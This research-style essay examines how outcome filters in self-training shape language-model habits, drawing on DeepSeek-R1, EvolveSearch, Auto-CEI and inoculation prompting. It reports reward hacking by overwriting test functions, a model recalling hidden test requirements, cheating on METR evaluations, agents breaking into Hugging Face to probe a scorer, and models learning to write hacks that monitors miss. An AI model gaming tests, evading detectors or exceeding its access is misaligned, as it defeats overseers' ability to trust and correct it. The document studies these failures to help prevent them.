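Stage 4 is outcome-filtered self-training on a large scale, and it produced about 600,000 reasoning traces. Mathematics accounts for 395,285 of the 804,745 examples in the combined set. As in STaR, training restarts from the original pretrained model. The traces came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the original model would probably not have written many of them, and the data is only loosely on-policy.

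DeepSeek reports sampling sixteen responses per question during reinforcement learning, but for stage 4 it says only that it sampled "multiple" responses. It also does not report the pass rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how much this filter could have raised the frequency of any habit.

DeepSeek checked correctness with fixed rules where it could. For other prompts, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer and the model's answer and used it to judge whether the model's answer was correct. The example prompt for this judge defines "correct" as free of any errors or omissions and "incorrect" as containing major errors. An answer with a minor slip fits neither definition, so its label depends on the judge. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks during reinforcement learning because it had seen models exploit them. It may have accepted a model as the judge for filtering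 because one round of filtering offers fewer opportunities to exploit a judge than thousands of training steps do.

Meta filtered samples for Llama 2 with a reward model, so tone or anything else raters like could help a response pass. DeepSeek's answer check doesn't measure tone, so the company had to control style separately.

### Choosing a style of reasoning

DeepSeek's stage 4 filter also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, so a trace with the right answer could still be removed because it was hard to read. In stage 2, the company preferred reasoning in the first person because users tend to find it more engaging. R1-Zero usually used "we" or avoided first-person pronouns, whereas R1 uses "I" more often. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may make users trust the model more than they should. It adds that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects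 DeepSeek's engineering and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

The rewriting probably contributed more to the first-person style than the filtering did, since annotators and a language model changed the wording directly. DeepSeek has better evidence about the effect of its reward for using one language, which it tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward. Adding the reward kept its language consistent but slightly lowered its coding scores. Changing this one criterion changed the model's behaviour to match, although the criterion was a reward in reinforcement learning rather than a filter.

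R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold during training, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Checking one's work plausibly helps to get answers right, so this fits the idea that rewarding outcomes also strengthens the habits that produce them. DeepSeek highlights a sharp rise in "wait" after step 8,000, but it doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, which may explain part of that rise.

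### Other disclosures

Several reports from 2026 give the counts that DeepSeek leaves out. These counts put an upper limit on how strongly filtering can select for a habit, since one round can multiply the habit's share of the samples by at most one divided by the overall pass rate.

| Work | Who wrote the traces | Collected | Kept | Largest possible increase in a habit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
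| *Fisher-R1* (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4,611 | 3,851 | 1.2 times |
| *Marathoner* (2026) | Kimi K3 | about 159,000 | 40,820 | 3.9 times |
| *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) | AI research agents | 15,792 | 2,397 | 6.6 times |

The figure of 159,000 assumes that Kimi K3 made one attempt at each of 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs. In *Fisher-R1*, which concerns statistical tests, the filter could do little to change conduct. The developers instead set the conduct by having the teacher model follow a fixed five-step workflow. *DiscoveryRSI* also filters within traces. Only about 2% of the tokens in its training sequences are outputs that the model learns to imitate, and the rest provide context.

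In the first two of these works, one model wrote the traces and another learned from them. *ActICL* (2026) is a clearer case of self-training. Each model attempts the tasks, and *ActICL* keeps 4,000 of its own traces to train it on. It keeps a trace only if the answer is fully correct, the tool calls are valid, and the model stayed within its resource limits. This filter therefore selects for efficiency as well as accuracy.

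*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "cheating filter" that checks how the model reached its result. The model sees a demonstration of a task and then makes up to six attempts, using tools such as web search. The filter rejects any trace in which the model solved the task by reading the demonstration instead of using the tools. STaR had no such check on its hinted traces. Copying a demonstration is presumably easier than doing the work, so filtering on outcomes alone would probably favour copying.

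Some developers filter problems as well as traces. For its self-generated data on reasoning with tools and on search, *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing up to four traces per problem and dropping the problem if all fail or all succeed. With four traces, a problem with a 50% pass rate is kept 87.5% of the time, and one with a 95% pass rate only 18.5% of the time. This concentrates training on problems where the model often fails, which is also where a reliable shortcut helps most. But if the shortcut works so well that every trace passes, the filter removes the problem.

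A developer who trains on a dataset that others have filtered also adopts their choices, possibly without knowing what they rejected. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, takes most of its fine-tuning data from selected datasets in Nvidia's Nemotron family.

### Selecting for more searching

The most explicit choice of conduct comes from Alibaba. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a web search tool. In each iteration, the model made sixteen attempts at each of 8,000 questions during reinforcement learning, with up to ten searches per attempt. Three rules then selected traces for fine-tuning:

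1. Keep traces with a reward of at least 0.7. Since the reward could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, this means a correct answer in the correct format.
2. If several traces for a question remain, keep the one with the most searches.
3. Pool the remaining traces with those from earlier iterations and keep the 2,000 with the most searches.

They fine-tuned the original model on those 2,000 traces and began the next iteration of reinforcement learning from there.

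Suppose five attempts at a question are correct and use two, two, three, three and five searches. The answer check keeps all five, which average three searches. The second rule keeps only the trace with five. With sixteen attempts per question, this rule has many more traces to select from than Corrêa and colleagues' preference for short plans did.

The average number of searches on test questions rose from one iteration to the next, as expected from the rules. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model gathering more information. They note that three searches were enough for most questions, so some of the extra searching may have been unnecessary. They counted searches only in models trained with the full method, with no comparison to a version trained without the preference for searching, so the reinforcement learning between filtering rounds might have caused some or all of the rise.

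Accuracy improved too, from 74.2% to 76.2% over three iterations on question sets like those in training. Reinforcement learning alone reached 73.8% after the same number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues describe each filtering rule as essential, but in another of their experiments, models trained without filtering on the number of searches scored between 75.2% and 75.6%, so this filter may have contributed little to accuracy.

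### What flawed tests would select for

In programming, traces are often filtered with unit tests. *Marathoner*, for example, keeps a trace only if the result passes every test. Two OpenAI audits of popular benchmarks show that such tests can be unreliable. Benchmarks should not be used as training data, but DeepSeek's reinforcement learning included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from a similar source, GitHub bug reports with accompanying tests.

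In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, a model must fix a fault in a real Python project without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one test imports a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description.

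The harder SWE-bench Pro also has many broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates the share at about 30%. Human-supervised AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. Besides strict tests and incomplete descriptions, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

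Neither audit looked at training. What a filter built on such tests would do is an inference from the selection formula.

| Flaw | What the filter would discard | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand unstated details | Correct fixes written another way | Guessing or remembering the original programmer's choices |
| Tests check unrequested functions | Fixes that do only what the user asked | Adding features that nobody requested |
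| Tests check too little | Little beyond obvious failures | Incomplete fixes, if they are easier to produce |
| The description is misleading | Work that follows the description | Ignoring instructions in favour of what the tests probably require |

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If nobody could pass a broken task unless its tests were too thin, the maximum pass rate would be about 75% by the human reviewers' figures, or about 77% by the agents' lower count of broken tasks. So unless both reviews overcounted, a model passed some tasks despite tests or descriptions that should have stopped it.

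A model can pass tests by relying on memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later release of the software and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." An outcome filter would keep this trace, and training on it would make both the recall and the reasoning about hidden tests more likely. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's experiment with honest code suggests that even a correct solution may pass on an unwanted habit through its reasoning.

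Models can also pass unit tests by copying existing fixes, which the tests cannot distinguish from original ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to their code.

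Flawed tests probably matter more as models improve. Of the 138 audited problems, which o3 often failed, 59.4% were flawed. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so a developer who drops easy problems risks raising the proportion of flawed ones. The rule in *Pistis Technical Report* helps by removing problems that no trace passes. But if one trace in ten passes a flawed problem by guessing a function's name, the rule keeps that problem 34% of the time, nearly twice as often as it keeps a sound problem with a 95% pass rate.

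DeepSeek had a better way to check tests for programming contests. For 7,655 problems, another of its models wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The company then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, to avoid excessive strictness, and selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed, to improve coverage. This method is harder to apply to bugs in real software, where there may be only one accepted fix and the tests were written to fit it.

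### When cheating counts as success

METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the definition of success. METR, an independent testing organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes such tasks half the time. In June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

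A developer using similar tasks to select training traces would face the same choice. Counting cheating as success would put those traces into the training set, while marking them as failures or discarding them would not. The last two options depend on detecting the cheating. If a detector catches 90% of clumsy cheating and 40% of subtle cheating, one round of filtering makes the ratio of subtle to clumsy cheating six times higher.

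METR is also concerned that if future models show much less undesirable behaviour, it may be because they have learned to avoid detection. It praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because that could lead the model to hide its intentions. A developer who filters traces by their reasoning has to weigh that risk against the benefit of removing bad reasoning from the training set.

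In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked. Early coverage by The Decoder had reported that the agents did it to steal solutions. About 700 agents took part. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score.

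The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents worked hard to get around it. Behaviour that depended so heavily on a belief about the scorer is some evidence of a goal, at least within that evaluation. However, METR relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

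### Tracing behaviour back to a filter

These observations do not show where the behaviour came from, and no public record ties a disposition in any of these models to one particular filter. An agent might focus on its scorer because reinforcement learning rewarded doing so, because fine-tuning data contained such reasoning, or because an impossible task left no honest way to finish. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, and its August investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. Even DeepSeek-R1, which is documented in detail, is hard to analyse this way because it went through two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning after the one that produced R1-Zero.

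Outsiders can investigate most thoroughly when a developer releases its data. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its post-training datasets and intermediate checkpoints. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an outside team reran the public recipe with 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but without the final reinforcement learning stage. Anyone can count how often a habit appears among the kept traces in a released dataset. To estimate pass rates, researchers also need either the rejected traces or the original model and filter, so that they can generate and filter new traces.

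Evaluators of closed models have had much less information on this question. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, but METR reports that the company's review did not change its conclusions. According to METR, evaluators need deep access to internal systems to check whether training merely teaches models to evade monitoring.

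For the August investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. The transcripts showed what the agents did in the evaluation, but not which traces OpenAI had trained the agents on. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' "motives" arose from training, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

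## Experiments that change the filter or the training context

Experimenters can train small models with different filters, although outsiders cannot rerun DeepSeek's or OpenAI's training this way. If the filter shapes a model's dispositions, changing the filter should change them in a predictable direction. Experimenters can also keep the training traces fixed and change only the accompanying prompts. If the model's behaviour then changes, the filter cannot have caused the change.

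### Dropping hacks and penalising them

An experiment from December 2025 compared two ways of using a hack detector during training. The experimenters used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 programming exercises. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. Nobody told the model that defining its own `run_tests()` would replace the real tests.

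Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of responses. When trained without any intervention, it found the loophole in every run, within about 100 steps. By the end of training, it was hacking 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway.

The experimenters then added a detector. In some runs they dropped flagged responses from training, and in others they kept them but subtracted 3 points from their reward. With a perfect detector, both methods worked and produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. Hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty, but it was at 0.9% and rising slowly when flagged responses were dropped, probably because correct solutions that also overwrote the tests did not count as hacks. These solutions stayed in the training data and became more common.

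With imperfect detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four of the runs that dropped flagged responses, but in only one of the runs that penalised them. However, at the same detector accuracy, dropping flagged responses left the model's score on new problems 2.3 points higher than penalising them did. A penalty applies to the whole response, so when the detector wrongly flags a good solution, training makes its good parts less likely too.

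Each version had only three runs, and most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a great deal of it, so a single run could determine the result of a comparison. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the same loophole with ten runs per version and twice as many training steps. They penalised responses flagged by a judge model or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in hacking, because the models learned to write hacks that the detectors missed. Simulated detectors with random errors did at least as well as the real ones, even at 70% accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

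In the December experiment, by contrast, penalties from a probe prevented hacking in all three runs. That probe was trained on hacks from the same environment, whereas the main probe in the later experiment was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the same environment, it also suppressed hacking. A developer may therefore need examples of a hack before they can filter it out reliably.

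### When dropping hacks is enough

These experiments used reinforcement learning, and only part of the comparison carries over to filtered imitation, which drops failures and has no penalties.

According to the selection formula, dropping flagged traces should reduce hacking only if hacks then pass the combined filter less often than other traces. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and never flags an honest trace, so that hacks pass 10% of the time. If other traces pass 20% of the time, each round of filtering halves the odds of hacking. With the same detector on harder problems, where other traces pass only 5% of the time, each round doubles the odds.

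Penalties have a similar threshold. In the coding environment, a hack earned 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when missed, which averages 0.8 with a 90% accurate detector. A properly formatted wrong answer earned only 0.5, so a model that can rarely solve the problems does better by hacking. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points once the model could solve roughly 35% of the problems. They also found that adding easier problems can reduce hacking, as both calculations predict.

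Another failure from the December experiment would probably carry over. In one run, the detector flagged more than half of all responses. The few hacks it missed then made up a large share of the remaining responses, and hacking became dominant within a few steps. A developer who checks only the number of rejected hacks could wrongly conclude that the detector was working.

### A filter that rewards admitting ignorance

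As with the true-or-false logic puzzles, an answer key favours guessing over admitting ignorance. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, designed a filter to change this. Their method, Auto-CEI, gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer −1. A refusal $y$ earns

$$R(y)=\frac{1-e^{-c_2(\mathrm{len}(y)-c_1)}}{1+e^{-c_2(\mathrm{len}(y)-c_1)}}$$

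where $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of reasoning steps before the model gives up. A refusal after $c_1$ steps earns zero, an earlier one loses points, and a later one gains them. The constant $c_1$ starts at the model's average number of steps. The researchers set $c_2$ so that a refusal two standard deviations longer than average earns 0.9, almost as much as a correct answer. The reward counts steps, so it cannot distinguish a serious attempt from padding.

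The researchers first had to create refusals for the filter to select. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the task, collected its answers, and added an admission of uncertainty to each wrong one. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting answers and repeated the process if it refused less than 25% of the time.

The main training used expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote several responses to every question, and the researchers added extra copies of the responses with higher rewards. They removed confident wrong answers completely. Short refusals could stay, but they received fewer extra copies. Once the model stopped improving, the researchers adjusted $c_1$ and trained again, looking for the value that maximised

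$$f=(1-\lambda)\times\text{precision}+\lambda\times(1-\text{refusal rate})$$

Precision is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. A developer who wants the model to attempt more questions chooses a higher $\lambda$.

The table divides all test questions into correct answers, refusals and confident errors. The last figure is what remains after subtracting the first two.

| Training | Logic puzzles: correct / refused / wrong (%) | Competition mathematics (%) | Block stacking (%) |
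|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on correct answers only | 68 / 0 / 32 | 42 / 0 / 58 | 71 / 0 / 29 |
| Refusal training only | 55 / 31 / 14 | 19 / 68 / 13 | 39 / 58 / 4 |
| Auto-CEI, $\lambda=0.2$ | 60 / 29 / 11 | 36 / 36 / 28 | 75 / 18 / 7 |
| Auto-CEI, $\lambda=0.5$ | 60 / 27 / 14 | 38 / 25 / 38 | 79 / 6 / 15 |

Auto-CEI cut confident errors by at least half compared with ordinary expert iteration when $\lambda$ was 0.2. Part of this reduction came from the preliminary refusal training, which had already made the model cautious. On mathematics, the filter then reduced refusals from 68% to 36% and raised confident errors from 13% to 28%.

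Comparing the two values of $\lambda$ gives better evidence of the developer's control, because both models had the same preliminary training and the same questions. Raising $\lambda$ reduced refusals and increased confident errors on all three tasks, as intended. But the two models may also have had different amounts of training, since $\lambda$ determines when the search for $c_1$ stops.

Zhao and colleagues found that a filter can adjust how readily a model gives up on a logic puzzle. They tested refusals on the same kinds of task that they had used in training, so the results don't show whether the model also becomes more candid about, say, medical questions. The model also sometimes declined to answer when its reasoning had reached the right result.

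### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting leaves the training responses unchanged but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the flaw in those responses. For example, if the training data contains code that special-cases a test, the prompt asks for code that works only on that test. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model shows less of the flaw than it would have after ordinary training.

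Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from these answers. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model responded in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead removed the capitals and left the Spanish.

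Another team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four faults.

| Model | Fault in the training responses | What the added instruction said | Result after removing the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that hardcodes the result of a visible test | Write code that works only on that test | Less hacking and more correct solutions |
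| Llama 3 8B Instruct | High ratings for every restaurant review that mentions ambiance | Such reviews have higher ratings | Recovered most of the lost accuracy with the best wording |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreement with users, who were always right in training | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions |
| Qwen 2 7B | Toxic but persuasive replies to online posts | Write a mean or harassing reply | Less harassment with four of five wordings |

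In the coding experiment, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training with two of the four instructions, even though every training response was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks without adopting the hacking. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt is not enough.

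### Why the same trace can teach something different

Fine-tuning pushes a model less strongly towards a response that is already likely under its prompt. When a model trains on a token that it assigns probability $p$, the push on that token's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is proportional to $1-p$. Suppose the first token of a hack has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% when the prompt includes a request for a hack. The push is then about ten times weaker with the request. What the model still learns may also apply mainly when the request is present.

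Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Let $h_0$ be the rate of the fault before training and $h_1$ the rate afterwards, both measured with an ordinary prompt. Let $h_s$ be the rate that the added instruction produces before training, and $h^*$ the rate that training aims for. Then

$$h_1-h_0 = k\,(h^*-h_s)$$

where $k$ measures how fully the change carries over to the ordinary prompt. If every training response is a hack, the instruction already produces hacks 70% of the time, and $k$ is one, then hacking rises by 30 percentage points. Without the instruction, a model that never hacked before would go all the way to 100%.

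The formula implies that developers can test instructions with little compute before training and choose the one that elicits the most hacking. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited a fault and how well it protected against that fault was between 0.57 and 0.90. The test failed for Qwen 2 7B on code because that model had no instruction training and none of the requests made it hack.

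Tan and colleagues found further support for this explanation. An instruction that described the flaw in a set of insecure code protected GPT-4.1 against emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaw did not. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned that fact.

The perfect-labels experiment made the opposite change. It deleted a request to hack before training, and hacking increased. In ordinary self-training, the developer also chooses the prompt that produces the traces. If that prompt asks for hacks, the model will write more of them and a flawed filter will keep them. Recontextualisation avoids this by using different prompts for sampling and training. The model can write its traces under an ordinary prompt, and the developer adds the request to hack only when training on them.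 *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* applied this idea to reinforcement learning.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes a related proposal, which is to label training examples with how they were evaluated. The labels are meant to teach the model how weak feedback relates to the behaviour developers want, whereas inoculation tries to keep flawed feedback from affecting the model's behaviour in normal use. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

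### Where inoculation fails

Small changes in wording can have a large effect. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but telling it to "respond" that way was much less effective. An instruction can also stop a model from learning a useful trait. When the training responses were both playful and empathetic, asking for playfulness during training kept the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, probably because playful responses tend to be warm. Wichers and colleagues also saw preliminary signs that protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models they tested became more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

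Results in reinforcement learning vary. Khalifa and colleagues added a hint about the loophole to the training prompts of two Qwen models. Both hacked nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never after the experimenters removed the hint. In the December experiment with overwritten tests, some inoculated runs ended with little hacking, while others learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that best protected against hacking also reduced programming skill the most.

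Attempts to inoculate a model before risky training have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) did this at an intermediate stage of training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one inoculated model gave misaligned responses to similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for an uninoculated model. On other questions, the figures were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompts worked better on the similar questions. *Shallow Beliefs* found that fine-tuning on invented documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

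A more serious concern is that some prompts may still trigger the unwanted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models behaved badly under several other system prompts, including a benign one, while the original model and models trained on secure code did not. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) also warns that a paraphrase of the training instruction can bring the behaviour back. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could therefore conclude that inoculation had removed the behaviour when it had only narrowed the conditions that trigger it.

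### Predicting which hacks will emerge

If developers could measure a rare disposition before selection made it common, they could change the filter in time. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate how often GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, would produce rare exploits. Its researchers gave the model the opening words of a line of reasoning that led to an exploit, let it continue, and counted the exploits. They then used importance sampling to correct for how unlikely the model was to have written that opening itself.

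To find natural-sounding openings, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then let the copy write its own reasoning. They tried to predict from the first few checkpoints whether each type of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses. Six of the 16 cases were positive. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.90 at the earlier cutoff and 1.00 at the later one. With openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, the scores were 0.27 and 0.52.

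EleutherAI's researchers warn that the task was too easy. Most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mainly had to identify which models had been trained on them. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning on supplied exploits instead of a reinforcement learning run. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their values. At the first checkpoint, the true exploit rate was about 100,000 times the estimate, and some later estimates exceeded 100%.

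The method missed early exploits because it looked for deliberate ones. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By a later checkpoint, the share had fallen to 16.7%. The exploits looked accidental at first and intentional later. If self-training follows the same course, a filter that searches the reasoning for bad intentions would miss many of the traces that start the process.

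### Predicting misalignment from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) make their predictions before training starts. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested each for 16 faults, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster has to predict whether a given dataset will increase a given fault in a given model by more than harmless training would. The test used 426 combinations of dataset, model and fault, with datasets and models that the forecaster had not learned from. The five test models were also stronger than the other 12.

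Leading models scored poorly when simply asked for a forecast, between 0.48 and 0.65 on the same measure that EleutherAI used. A more structured method reached 0.80. In this method, an AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages the fault and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the fault usually emerges and how often the target model already shows it. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, where chance would give 50%, the method was right 69.7% of the time.

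The dataset affected the outcome more than the target model or the type of fault did. This supports the idea that whoever chooses the training data has considerable influence. But the datasets ranged from harmless astronomy questions to examples written to induce a fault, so they differed much more than two filtered sets of one model's traces would.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter suspicious examples out of 1,000 ordinary conversations, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. On multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment, or tied for the least, in all four models. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit over no filtering was within the margin of error. The forecasts cover only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of about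 1,000 examples, and nobody has shown that they work for repeated rounds of self-training.

### How much control the filter's author has

A filter's designer can control behaviour that is visible in the traces and already varies between them. Changing $\lambda$ made Auto-CEI's models more or less willing to refuse, and accurately filtering out hacks held the hacking rate below 1% when it would otherwise have reached 79%. But both kinds of control depend on conditions that the filter does not create. The models had to be trained separately to refuse before any filter could select refusals, and a detector that misses some hacks works only if honest attempts succeed often enough to compete with the missed hacks.

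Inoculation prompting shows that knowing exactly which traces passed a filter is not enough to predict what a model will learn from them. The same responses, all of them hacks, can produce a model that hacks or one that writes more correct code than before, depending on an instruction in the training prompts that users never see. A developer who controls the filter but lets someone else write those prompts therefore controls only part of what the model learns. This evidence is about dispositions such as hacking, refusing and agreeing with users. None of these interventions tested whether a model would pursue an outcome by new means once its usual method stopped working.
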